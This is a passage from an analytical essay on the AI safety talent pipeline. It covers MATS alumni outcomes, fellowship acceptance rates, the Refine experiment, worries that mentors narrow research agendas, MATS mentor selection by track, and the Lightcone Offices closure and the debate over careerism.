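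The increase of 105 people since the start of the course equaled more than a quarter of everyone McAleese had counted in AI safety in 2022, including governance and policy, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field had no room. But BlueDot Impact's published figure doesn't separate salaried jobs from grants and PhDs, so someone stuck on the path that worried the FAR AI researcher would count among the 123. The other 219 people who had received offers weren't working full time on AI safety, and it is unclear how many had tried to.

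MATS counted jobs separately from independent work when it surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024. Of 72 respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on the control of AI systems, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. More than half of those without an alignment job or internship were therefore working independently, which fits the description of independent research as the default path quite well. Still, respondents were more likely to have a job or internship in the field than to be working independently.

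Just over half of the respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer, or at most about 25 people. MATS didn't publish how many others had applied and failed earlier, so these answers are weak evidence of how hard it was to get hired. 39% wanted job recommendations when asked what would help them now. One alumnus had been applying for suitable safety positions for years and had found short-term grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they had met at MATS made it bearable.

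The respondents were 46% of about 157 alumni, so the true share with alignment jobs could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the 85 who didn't respond had one, to 76%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share is probably below the 49% found among respondents.

The most worrying figures are for scholars whom MATS had kept on for extra months of research. MATS reported in December that 61% of those in the extension that began in spring 2024 were working full time on AI safety. But only 6%, or about two people if the figures cover all 36 scholars, were at technical safety organisations, where their training could continue. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing PhDs and 17% had not found employment. These scholars had more supervised research experience than most newcomers,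 and three quarters of them had published something. Less than half a year had passed since the extension, so some may have found posts later.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, when more than 450 people had been through the program. MATS (2026) published the results in a review of how it selects fellows, and notes in the review that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. A table covering 106 of the respondents puts 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations and 50% to 100% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, so the two categories must overlap heavily. The written summary gives a different range for safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more. Some of the groups in the table have as few as four people. None of these percentages can be treated as an employment rate.

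The same survey is more useful for showing how MATS helped. Thirty-two respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Skills make a person more productive in any post, but a CV or a reference mainly helps one candidate get ahead of another. If the number of posts is fixed, a program that provides good references changes who gets a post but not how many people do.

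Christopher Clay looked beyond MATS in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, collecting 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships in research, governance and journalism. Clay estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety, but had no formal definition of such work, classified people using AI tools and personal judgement, and advised readers to treat the result as a rough indication. The sample also included only people who had listed a fellowship publicly, which those who had left the field might not do.

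A simpler count in the same data is more reliable. Of the alumni, 11% went on to do another fellowship. The share was 20% at ERA, a research fellowship based in Cambridge, and 7% at MATS. Clay found this inefficient, because all nine programs were supposed to be advanced enough to lead to a job. But a commenter thought it natural for some people to need six months to change careers where others need three. The profiles don't show who had applied for jobs in between, so both could be right.

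### Missing comparison groups

None of these follow-ups shows whether the graduates would have found the same work without the program. Laura Thomas-Walters, a specialist in evaluation who was new to AI safety, checked 17 programs for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims, and MATS was among the more open. Thomas-Walters pointed out that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without any stipend. People that determined might well have entered the field anyway.

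Thomas-Walters proposed a remedy that uses the scores programs already give applicants. Programs accept applicants who score above some line. Those just below the line are probably about as good as those just above it, so a difference in their careers 18 months later would be mostly due to the program. The scores seem noisy enough for this comparison. When a senior researcher revisited earlier ratings of 60 junior researchers, the average had barely changed, but individual ratings had typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest performers had first been rated "below average".

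Small cohorts are the main practical difficulty. Suppose a program compared 60 fellows with 60 applicants it had narrowly rejected, and half of the rejected group were working in AI safety anyway. The program would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if the share of fellows working in the field differed by about 25 percentage points or more. Thomas-Walters therefore wanted several programs to pool their data.

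Someone who had worked on another program, ML4Good, objected that its organisers ran it mostly for the best three people in a group of 15, who would never be included in a comparison of borderline applicants. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants were also the most likely to find a job without help, so the program might make the most difference to borderline applicants. That seems right about whether applicants get a job at all, but a program could still help a very strong applicant found an organisation or start work a year earlier.

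Kidd, replying for MATS, similarly said that its main aim was to get people into the field as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. He was sceptical of choosing fellows by lottery because mentors are volunteers who want to pick the best people, and a weaker cohort would waste their time. He also said that MATS's largest funder had evaluated it in detail without publishing the results, and that MATS was working on a new analysis of its own. Thomas-Walters pointed out that Kidd's objections to a lottery don't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants.

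Even a perfect study of applicants could establish only that a fellow got a job because of the program, not that the employer would otherwise have left the post empty or filled it with someone worse. Testing that would require asking employers how long their vacancies stay open, how often they readvertise them, and who came second. Thomas-Walters had seen no public tests of this kind. The case for training more people depends on a shortage of good candidates, while the FAR AI researcher's case depends on a shortage of posts. After four years, nobody had published the hiring data needed to decide between them.

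### Fellowships and jobs in 2026

The number of people in training has since grown far beyond the numbers that worried the critics. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, a little above the forecast by Kairos and Constellation. In 2025, the whole field had only about 600 people doing technical work. Some people complete two fellowships and some already have jobs, but employing even half of the rest would require a great many new posts. Żurek had been involved in the field for only four months and relied heavily on material from MATS, though several people with more experience commented on the draft.

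Getting into a fellowship has also become very hard. Żurek found that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022. For summer 2026, it offered places to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants, a little over 5%, after using a language model to filter out the weakest applications and score the rest. Wasil could call the competition for fellowships normal in 2023, when many PhD programs accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, but it is now fiercer than in those programs.

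Low acceptance rates exaggerate the surplus somewhat, because people apply to several programs at once. Someone who applied to ten fellowships, with an independent 3% chance at each, would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one place. Many fellowships also admit fewer people than they have room for, even though they may reject hundreds. The commenter from ML4Good said that a program with room for 25 might find only 15 applicants who meet its standard, and run with 15.

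The same thing happens with jobs outside research. Żurek reports that openings for generalists, who run programs or keep an organisation working, often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. In 2025, a young critic who had struggled to get into the field blamed the programs for this. The critic counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to do research. Those three accepted no more than 2% of applicants. Since a research fellowship was the usual way to prove commitment, people with a talent for management or politics either tried to become researchers or gave up.

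A hiring manager disputed part of this, writing that it was possible to teach a researcher to manage people but not to give someone with a business degree enough technical understanding to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed from experience, and the critic conceded the point. This is a good defence of recruiting technical people for technical leadership, but it doesn't apply much to finance, operations or public communication, where the field also has trouble finding people.

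The shortage of staff outside research can also reduce the number of research jobs. An organisation without a capable head of operations may be unable to grow, so filling that one post could allow it to hire several researchers. Grantmaking is short of people too. Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety, and they have so little time that they pass over promising proposals. In early 2023 newcomers had to worry about whether funders had money left, but the obstacle now may be that no one has time to read their applications.

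There is little evidence on the founding of new organisations, where the FAR AI researcher saw the main obstacle. Żurek guesses that founders start a few tens of AI safety organisations a year, and found no solid data on whether the field has too few founders. McAleese's figures imply about three a year, but Żurek's guess also includes organisations outside technical research. There are now several incubators like the one proposed in the 2023 thread. They tend to want founders with some standing in the field, which people usually get through the research fellowships.

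MATS has responded to the shortage of founders while also training more researchers. In 2026 it went from two rounds a year to three. It also added a track for people who want to found organisations or do field-building, which means adding people or institutions to the field (MATS, 2026). The extra researchers may find fewer junior posts. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years.

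## How mentoring and recruitment kept new researchers on existing agendas

Adam Shimi argued in a July 2022 essay for Conjecture that even if every newcomer had found a mentor and a job, most would have ended up working on ideas the field already had. The essay explained the thinking behind Refine and focused on conceptual research, which means formulating possible solutions to alignment or clarifying its basic notions. More people were entering the field, but Shimi thought the great majority of them were working on experiments instead.

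### Shimi's argument

Shimi started from the judgement that no existing approach to alignment seemed likely to yield a full solution, particularly if powerful AI arrived soon. Many of them might still be productive mistakes, meaning failures that later researchers can build on.

In Shimi's view, the history of science shows that hard problems are usually solved by many people who approach them in different ways and find different bits of evidence, which somebody may put together at the end. A lone genius who sees through the irrelevant details is rarer. One of the books Shimi cited, Hasok Chang's *Is Water H2O?*, covers the early study of electrolysis and of atoms. After John Dalton proposed his atomic theory, chemists took about half a century to agree that water's formula was H2O. The example supports trying a variety of approaches, but the process may be too slow for anyone who expects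 to have much less time than that.

Shimi then argued that newcomers pick up research skills from their mentors along with "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what sort of thing the problem is. Someone who learns the field from Hubinger, for example, learns to worry that training will give a network goals that differ from those its developers intended. That person may later reject all of Hubinger's proposed solutions and still find it hard to see alignment as anything but a problem of hidden goals.

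Almost every attempt to train conceptual researchers relied heavily on mentoring by existing ones, so expanding those programs would mostly add people to existing agendas. This is why Shimi called MATS an accelerated PhD. Shimi thought that the latest AI Safety Camp, which Shimi had helped run, had the same limitation, and that Ngo's assumptions strongly influenced the reading course. People could avoid this by working alone, but then they got almost no feedback, since even established researchers received little on the Alignment Forum.

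The claim about mentors is the least well supported part of the argument. Shimi gave no examples of alignment researchers who had tried to leave their mentor's framework and failed. The published surveys of MATS alumni are mainly about jobs and skills, so it is hard to tell how many alumni stayed on their mentor's agenda. PhD students also inherit their supervisors' view of a subject, and some later overturn it.

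### The cost of shared assumptions

Shimi didn't put numbers on the value of variety, but invented ones can illustrate how large it might be. Suppose that ten teams each have a 5% chance of solving alignment. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one team succeeds is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

Now suppose that all ten teams rely on the same assumption, which is 10% likely to be true, and that each team succeeds half the time if it is. Every team still has a 5% chance, but the probability that at least one succeeds is only

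0.10 × (1 − 0.5^10) ≈ 0.10

The table adds two cases in between, where each group of teams relies on a different assumption with the same 10% chance of being true.

| How the ten teams divide | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| One group of ten | 10% |
| Two groups of five | 18% |
| Five groups of two | 32% |
| Ten separate teams | 40% |

Adding researchers who rely on the same assumption soon stops helping much. Three teams that share an assumption would already have a combined 9% chance of success, and even a hundred such teams could not exceed 10%.

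However, all this assumes that unusual ideas are as promising as established ones. Ten independent teams with a 1% chance of success each would have a combined chance of 9.6%, slightly lower than if they worked as a single group. So someone who thinks the established approaches are more than about five times as promising as the alternatives should prefer that everyone work on the established ones.

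Kidd's view falls between these positions. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from early 2026, he said that the field had historically concentrated too much on whichever agendas looked best, and that a portfolio of agendas was much better. But he still considered the central ideas the best bets, and he wouldn't advise someone who is very good at running experiments to try to invent a new paradigm instead.

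### Refine as a test

Refine was Shimi's attempt to train people without giving them a specialist's assumptions. As its generalist mentor, Shimi tried to see the value and the problems in almost any approach. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for the program. In choosing participants, Shimi looked first for resourcefulness, then for access to unusual ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment. The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. None was British or American. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

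The program began in August 2022 with two weeks on how science progresses and what makes alignment hard to study. For the next ten weeks, participants came up with ideas and discussed with Shimi the assumptions behind each idea, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If they saw no clear way to take an idea further, they wrote it up and started on another. Otherwise they explored the questions the discussion had raised.

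Shimi measured success by whether each participant had a radically different agenda, and by that measure the result was 0 out of 5. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a field-building project, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi was still happy with much of what the participants had done. They had published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several alignment researchers said that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end.

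Shimi's explanation in Conjecture's November 2022 retrospective starts with recruitment. Shimi had advertised on websites and chat groups used by rationalists and by effective altruists, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The applicants were therefore alike in many ways, and Shimi thought the program had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. Selection was another problem. To develop an agenda right after a program, a person has to want to work on conceptual alignment immediately, cope with the strains of independent research, generate ideas and learn from mistakes. Each participant needed to improve in at least one of these respects.

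Shimi also blamed the program's content. Much of the discussion had been about two of Shimi's own ideas, so even a generalist mentor had taught a particular way of thinking. In hindsight, Shimi would have started with more exercises, more criticism of existing models of alignment and a broad overview of current research. This last suggestion partly conflicts with the original argument. If people need to know the existing approaches well before they can produce something different, learning from established researchers may hinder new ideas less than Shimi had thought.

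Five participants are too few to settle the question. If the program had given each of them a 10% chance of producing a radically different agenda, which would be impressive, all five would still have failed 59% of the time. The result is good evidence only against success rates above about 45%. Shimi also judged the participants within weeks of the program's end, which is very little time to develop a new agenda.

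Refine also had no comparison group. Shimi's examples of success were people like Wentworth, Christiano and Hubinger, and very few researchers meet that standard. Nobody applied it to five MATS scholars from the same year, and it might be that none of them would have met it either. So Refine doesn't show whether generalist mentors are better or worse than specialists at producing new agendas. Conjecture didn't run Refine again, partly because Shimi thought MATS was doing well and was open to some of Refine's ideas, and partly because Shimi had come to doubt the value of training others when time is short.

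### Deference

Shimi worried that newcomers would inherit a mentor's way of posing the question, which can happen even when they check every argument the mentor gives. Mentors can also narrow a field if newcomers defer to them, but that is more obvious.

MATS replied to the charge that scholars deferred to their mentors in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. It told scholars to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn a mentor's view well enough to reason with it without assuming it is right. A month into the in-person program, each scholar had to submit a research plan describing the danger they were addressing, how their project would reduce it and what they would produce by when. Scholars usually shared an office with others who had the same mentor, but MATS tried to mix these groups in housing and in discussions of Alignment 201, a more advanced reading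 course. The seminar speakers held opposing views, and several scholars changed mentors when their research interests diverged.

These measures probably reduce deference, because scholars can't easily write down how a project is supposed to reduce a danger without thinking about whether it will. The measures are less likely to change the assumptions scholars inherit from a mentor, since a scholar can write an excellent plan entirely within the mentor's framework. The changes of mentor show that at least some scholars felt free to disagree, but MATS doesn't say how many changed, and those scholars went from one existing agenda to another.

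One reader thought that MATS was worrying about the wrong thing and that many of the field's naive ideas came from beginners who had learned from other beginners. This reader wanted the field to defer more to experienced people, at least at first. The objection is reasonable, since MATS itself told critics that scholars spent far more time with their peers than with their mentors. MATS answered that it did select scholars for their ability to learn a mentor's view. It thought that failing to learn from experts risked growing a field of overconfident novices, and that uncritical agreement became a risk once people had learned from them.

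Scholars can also pick up a mistaken view from their community. One alumnus of the second MATS round left believing that language models merely simulate text and are therefore unlikely to become dangerous without a lot of further training. The alumnus repeated this in a public talk to people learning about alignment, later decided it was wrong, and partly blamed ideas that were popular at the time. Mixing scholars across housing and discussion groups doesn't help much when most of the groups share the same view.

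### Where applicants came from

MATS recruited in much the same places as Refine. In 2023, it relied mainly on word of mouth, AI safety chat groups, the job boards of AGI Safety Fundamentals and 80,000 Hours, and two forums popular with rationalists and effective altruists. It asked people who registered interest in the summer 2023 round how they had heard about the program, and cited the 381 responses as evidence that its scholars generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. But the respondents had only registered interest, so they may not have resembled the scholars whom mentors chose.

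MATS treated this narrow recruitment as an advantage. It wanted people who were motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from AI, because others might use their training to advance capabilities. For the same reason, it required the background knowledge taught in AGI Safety Fundamentals. Both policies probably made scholars less likely to end up in capabilities research, but they also made scholars more likely to arrive with the same picture of the problem. MATS couldn't fully satisfy both the critics who worried about capabilities and those who worried about uniformity.

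MATS broadened its advertising for summer 2023, with a post on Twitter and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. These hadn't brought in many applicants by May. MATS also advertised more to AI safety student groups, which probably did less to vary its applicants.

### Leventov's open letter

The content of the training could narrow the field too. Roman Leventov, who had spent ten years as a software engineer, made this criticism in his April 2023 post *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*. Leventov thought aspiring alignment researchers spent too much time on machine-learning courses, which mostly teach engineering. Leventov considered this of little use except to people going into mechanistic interpretability, Olah's field, and thought others would do better to learn cognitive science and the philosophy of science, because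 independent researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field have to judge their own methods.

University students learn to do this from their supervisors over several years. MATS scholars had only months, and what they learned depended on how well their mentor understood the philosophy of science. Leventov therefore wanted MATS to teach it directly. Leventov found only two seminars in the previous round that came close to doing so: a debate about how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing.

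Leventov also thought that newcomers paid too much attention to language models, which other kinds of AI might soon replace. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had predicted in 2023 that nobody would be using models of that type by 2028. The leading systems are still language models, so newcomers who studied them after 2023 have not wasted their time so far.

One commenter called the letter "just wrong" in several ways. The commenter argued that engineering teaches people to think concretely about complex systems, and that software engineers can run experiments so quickly that it is harder for them to stay wrong. Leventov replied that the complaint was about machine-learning engineering in particular, and that people learn faster by reading about others' failures than by failing themselves. The commenter also noted that MATS was partly meant to supply staff for organisations such as Redwood and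 Anthropic. Leventov agreed that someone who joins a team with a clear agenda has less need for philosophy of science, which is a large concession because many MATS alumni have taken such jobs.

MATS replied that its previous round had included several workshops and regular individual meetings on research strategy, and that it was planning more workshops on originality. It listed work by more than a dozen mentors, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to the theory of how AI systems might come into conflict. Leventov was pleased and said MATS already seemed to be doing most of what the letter proposed.

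Leventov and Shimi both wanted newcomers to know more philosophy of science, but they also disagreed in the discussion. Leventov thought the field needed only five to seven conceptual approaches, or even fewer. Each would cover part of the problem, and developers who used more than three or four together would cover nearly all of it. Leventov also thought developers were more likely to use approaches that already had some momentum, so most new people should work on those. If Leventov is right, the calculation above exaggerates the value of variety, because it treats the approaches as rivals, one of which has to succeed alone. One of MATS's directors was less confident and saw some chance that alignment would require a radically new paradigm.

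Another commenter suspected that scholars often took their projects from Nanda's published list of open problems, mostly to build skills. Working through known problems is a sensible way to learn, but a published list can also direct many people to the same agenda, including people who have never met Nanda.

### Who chooses the agendas now

A third commenter thought that Leventov should have written to the mentors, because MATS probably deferred to them on how to do research. MATS confirmed that mentors had the final say on which projects to offer and how to supervise them, and that its own seminars and workshops were optional. MATS has since gained a good deal of influence over the range of agendas by choosing among mentors. In summer 2022, it accepted everyone who applied to mentor. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 scholars in total, but MATS expected to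 take 80. By then there were enough people willing to mentor, though good mentors may have been scarce.

MATS describes the process as a "chain of trust". Its staff choose advisors, the advisors help choose mentors, the mentors choose scholars, and the scholars often choose specific projects. That winter, 12 advisors rated the would-be mentors from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to offset possible biases among the advisors. Half of the advisors worked on interpretability and half on the control or adversarial testing of AI systems, with some overlap, and only one worked on the mathematical theory of agents.

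| Track | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Share accepted | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

Interpretability was the most popular track among applicants and had the lowest acceptance rate. The low rate was at least partly deliberate. After the winter 2023–24 round, MATS had said it would set up an advisory board and reduce the dominance of interpretability. If MATS had accepted mentors in proportion to applications, interpretability would have had about 11 of the 38 mentors instead of 7. A central program can evidently counter a trend that individual mentors would have reinforced, although this gives a dozen advisors a lot of influence over what newcomers work on.

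MATS at first kept its advisors' names private so that the advisors would rate people honestly. After a reader objected that outsiders couldn't judge the process from statistics alone, MATS named the advisors who agreed to be identified, including Shlegeris, Nanda and Hobbhahn. For the summer 2025 round, it added several more, including Gietelink Oldenziel, who had taken part in Refine.

Mentors tend to choose scholars whose experience is close to their own work. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, one applicant recalled that mentors asked mostly about two earlier projects and much less about software engineering or conceptual work. The applicant concluded that research experience relevant to the mentor's interests mattered far more than any other kind.

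In 2026, MATS built a similar preference into its central scoring. For experimental research, *Stream–applicant matching* bases 50% of an applicant's score on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. MATS multiplied the research skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the groups they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. A strong researcher from a distant field could therefore lose up to 20 points out of 100 before a mentor read the application. Machine-learning engineering counted for 17.5% of the total and mathematics for 7%, a balance Leventov would presumably dislike.

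The penalty for distant experience is odd, because Kidd had told The Cognitive Revolution a few months earlier that new research ideas would come mainly from senior researchers. He also said that the person who should be looking for them is typically an expert in another area. A mentor who needs help with a particular experiment has good reason to prefer someone who has done similar ones, but the field as a whole might gain more from the outsider.

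MATS also asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored them on how closely their ranking matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes this as one way the program tried to find out whether people were working on AI safety for the right reasons. The score may well filter out people with little interest in the subject, but someone who has thought hard about the risks and reached an unusual conclusion could also score badly.

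Connections also helped applicants get into MATS. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) sorted applicants' references into eight types and found that those from AI safety organisations had the strongest association with being selected. These references were only modestly associated with fellows' performance in the program, and other parts of the application accounted for most of that association. The review nevertheless recommended pointing out such references to mentors in the next round.

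Fellows have some choice. Of the 108 people who accepted places in summer 2026, 61% joined one of their three top-ranked groups. According to MATS, fellows working with Anthropic's mentors in the autumn round can propose projects or choose from those the mentors suggest.

Some alumni have also started their own agendas. Kidd's examples include Jesse Hoogland, of the research organisation Timaeus, and Paul Riechers, of the research organisation Simplex, and he thought there were probably dozens more. Even a handful would show that an accelerated PhD can produce new research directions. But with 446 alumni by then, most people who go through MATS could still be joining existing agendas.

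### An insular community

The people who fund, supervise and do this research often know each other well. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work, live and socialise with one another, and sometimes with their funders. MATS and ARENA get much of their money from a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism. The best known is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder.

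These connections save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. But the article argues that a close community can mistake groupthink for truth and let a few ideas dominate. Its main example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some academics who study language models complained that the new trainees ignored the mainstream literature and reinvented existing methods.

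By the time the article appeared, MATS had already cut the share of its mentors working on interpretability, and Google DeepMind had just announced that it was pulling back from some of its interpretability work. So a close community can also turn away from a popular approach fairly quickly. But if its members all move to the next favourite together, they will still explore only a few approaches at a time.

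Students sometimes choose the agenda and their supervisors follow. The interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the demand for advisors had pushed some academics who study language into mechanistic interpretability.

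## Whether fast growth attracted people for status and career reasons

Researchers, mentors and funders in AI alignment mostly know each other, so a good reputation can bring a newcomer a desk, a grant or a job. By 2022, some people in the field suspected that these rewards were attracting newcomers who cared more about them than about alignment. Lightcone Infrastructure closed one of its biggest projects because of this worry.

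### The Lightcone Offices

In August 2021, Lightcone opened a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. Between 500 and 600 people used it, including guests. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, 2023) puts the running costs at about $70,000 a month for rent, $35,000 for food and drink and $5,000 for contractors. Adding about $75,000 a year for staff time brings the total to roughly $1.4 million a year.

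Habryka runs Lightcone, and Pace helped run the offices. In January 2023 they told members that the offices would close, and the last day was 24 March. Running two sites was a practical problem because Lightcone also owned a run-down hotel in Berkeley, and Pace wanted to spend at least a fifth of each week in the offices to notice how the culture was changing. Cost had little to do with the closure, since Pace expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying.

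Habryka had a more fundamental reason. He had valued the offices because he thought the community around them was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He began to doubt this before FTX collapsed, and doubted it much more afterwards. He now thought the community was likely enough to be doing harm that he couldn't justify helping it grow indiscriminately. Part of the harm he had in mind was that people worried about AI had sped up its development. He and Pace also thought the community had started to reward the wrong things.

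Closing the offices may not have changed much for the people in them. One commenter understood that, within a few weeks, the organisations based there had raised money for a new office from the same group of funders.

### How reputation came to matter

Lightcone invited people whose work its staff respected, and also people in good standing in the wider community, such as those with a large grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Pace wrote that the second criterion had dominated in the last year. Lightcone was therefore giving people resources partly because someone else had already done so, and a newcomer with one grant could get a desk near people who might help them get another.

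Pace's most extreme example was FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had gained the community's trust through years of involvement, sophisticated views on ethics and large donations. Pace expected that Lightcone would have let Bankman-Fried work in the offices if they had existed five years earlier and he had asked.

Before the offices closed, Pace interviewed the leaders of three organisations based there and 13 other members. One of them often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or was trying to work out how "the system of reward" operated, because the questions sounded so similar. They could sound similar even if most newcomers were sincere, since someone who wants to do good research also has to find out what funders like. Pace also remembered a new arrival who was looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano", a phrase picked up from a colleague,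 but knew little about Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI.

Pace believed that people who showed any intelligent thought about alignment were quickly treated as "great researchers" whom newcomers should learn from, although fewer than a dozen people had produced really great work. When a reader asked who these people were, Pace answered several of the reader's other points but not this one. A more innocent explanation is that mentors were scarce. A program that can't find enough experienced supervisors will ask less experienced ones, and newcomers will naturally assume that anyone chosen to teach them is an authority.

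Status also affected who was kept out. Habryka felt strong social pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward. He gave in, and later thought this was probably a terrible mistake. He worried that founding the offices had created a social hierarchy with little connection to anything he valued, and he was himself anxious about being left out of some inner circle.

Habryka thought the pressure to conform had become worse after FTX's money disappeared, because more projects were in danger and it mattered more to seem reasonable and competent. If money had been the main cause of these problems, they should have eased. So competition for grants may have encouraged status-seeking at least as much as the amount of money available did.

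A researcher who had worked in the offices almost from the start suggested charging for desks, even if grants covered most of the price. Free space attracts more people than it can hold, so the organisers have to turn some away and tend to choose by status. The researcher also advised choosing people for a quality that some prestigious people lack, such as a desire to understand how agents work. Another commenter objected that this could commit the office to one approach to alignment.

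### A four-day workshop instead of a desk

Pace also thought Lightcone had invested too much in people before getting to know them. Many MATS scholars had come to the offices for two and a half months. Pace would have preferred to think with them at a four-day workshop and then support a smaller number of the best. Only a few scholars had written great posts on LessWrong, the discussion site that Lightcone runs. Pace guessed that much stricter selection would have saved a lot of money and kept 80% of the value.

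A workshop might well reveal whether someone thinks independently, but it can't show whether they can finish a research project. MATS sometimes found even two months too short to judge a scholar. An ambitious newcomer would find it easier to seem sincere for four days than for ten weeks. Stricter selection would have turned away some people who gained a lot from being there. One scholar estimated that talking to other alignment researchers in the offices had more than tripled their rate of learning, compared with working away from such researchers.

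### How much work aimed at legitimacy

In October 2022, before FTX collapsed, Habryka wrote that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to "make AI Alignment seem legit". Habryka and Pace published this claim in March 2023, and commenters tried to quantify it.

| Who | What they estimated | Share aimed at legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka | Funding and full-time people in the whole field | About 70% |
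| Another commenter | The field | 10–20% |
| Rohin Shah | Effort of DeepMind's two alignment teams | About 10% |
| Rohin Shah | Motivation behind those teams' work | Between 10% and 50% |

The commenter thought that Redwood, MIRI, Conjecture and most independent researchers were simply trying to make progress. Habryka, who helped make grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, disagreed about the independent researchers. He said the most common reason he saw for doing a PhD was a wish to make the field look legitimate. He also put all of DeepMind's alignment work in this category, though he said its researchers meant well.

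Shah, who worked on that research, called this "pretty wild". He said about 20% of the teams' effort had gone towards legitimacy during a project on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system learns a goal that fits its training but pursues the wrong thing in new situations. Other researchers had already identified the problem, so the project's examples were mainly meant to convince people that it was real. Habryka remembered Shah saying nearly all of the work at DeepMind was like this. The two concluded that Shah had probably been talking about his collaborators on that one project. Habryka also said he meant people's motives, not how they spent their time. Shah didn't know how anyone could measure motives, but guessed the share was between 10% and 50%.

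Another commenter suspected that the estimates for the whole field covered different groups of people, and guessed that this explained about 10–30% of the gap between the estimates. Habryka seemed to include Anthropic's capabilities researchers, as well as people who had received a safety grant and gone on to do a PhD without producing any alignment research. The commenter who said 10–20% seemed to leave most of these people out.

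The choice of denominator seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two estimates. Suppose that 15% of 300 alignment researchers, or 45 people, were mainly seeking legitimacy. Raising the share to 70% would require adding 550 people to the field, all of them mainly seeking legitimacy. Habryka's figure also accounted for funding, so a few expensive groups could have raised it, but he and the other commenter clearly disagreed about individual groups as well.

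Habryka and Shah may also have understood "legitimate" differently. One reader had first assumed that Habryka meant people who tried to make alignment prestigious so that they could feel important and secure in their careers. Shah was talking about explaining to other AI researchers what the field is and why it matters. Habryka said that he meant to include such explanations, and that he thought it reasonable for some people to give them. He worried that most of the field was doing so, and that people could easily slip from explaining alignment into promoting themselves.

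The 70% figure therefore does not estimate how many people were careerists. Someone who spends a year persuading sceptical colleagues that AI could be dangerous may be giving up more prestigious work to do it.

There are good reasons to make a field credible. Companies are unlikely to employ many safety researchers if their senior scientists think the problem is imaginary. Much of the later growth in safety jobs came from AI companies and governments, which had to take the subject seriously first. Habryka himself liked the effects of DeepMind's list of specification gaming examples, in which AI systems followed the letter of their instructions but not the intention. Shah had argued years earlier that alignment research could be useful even if it didn't solve the technical problem, though he didn't think legitimacy should be its main aim.

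A field can gain credibility by avoiding its most important claims. One commenter gave two examples: funding professors who describe their existing work as alignment, and leaving the worry that AI could kill everyone out of papers. The commenter thought such efforts had made it easier for companies to claim to care about alignment when they didn't. Habryka also worried that people had begun to judge research by how it would affect others' opinions rather than by whether it was true.

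### How good the evidence is

The evidence for careerism is mostly insiders' impressions. Pace wrote that there were many more careerists than two years earlier, but nobody had surveyed newcomers' motives at either time. The people in the offices were also an unusual sample, because Lightcone had chosen many of them for their reputation.

Some of the anecdotes are weak evidence. Pace was troubled that someone with less than a year in the community had listed "Biorisk" as an area of expertise on a conference profile. A reader replied that the form gave little guidance on what counted as expertise, so the person might have just listed what they were working on.

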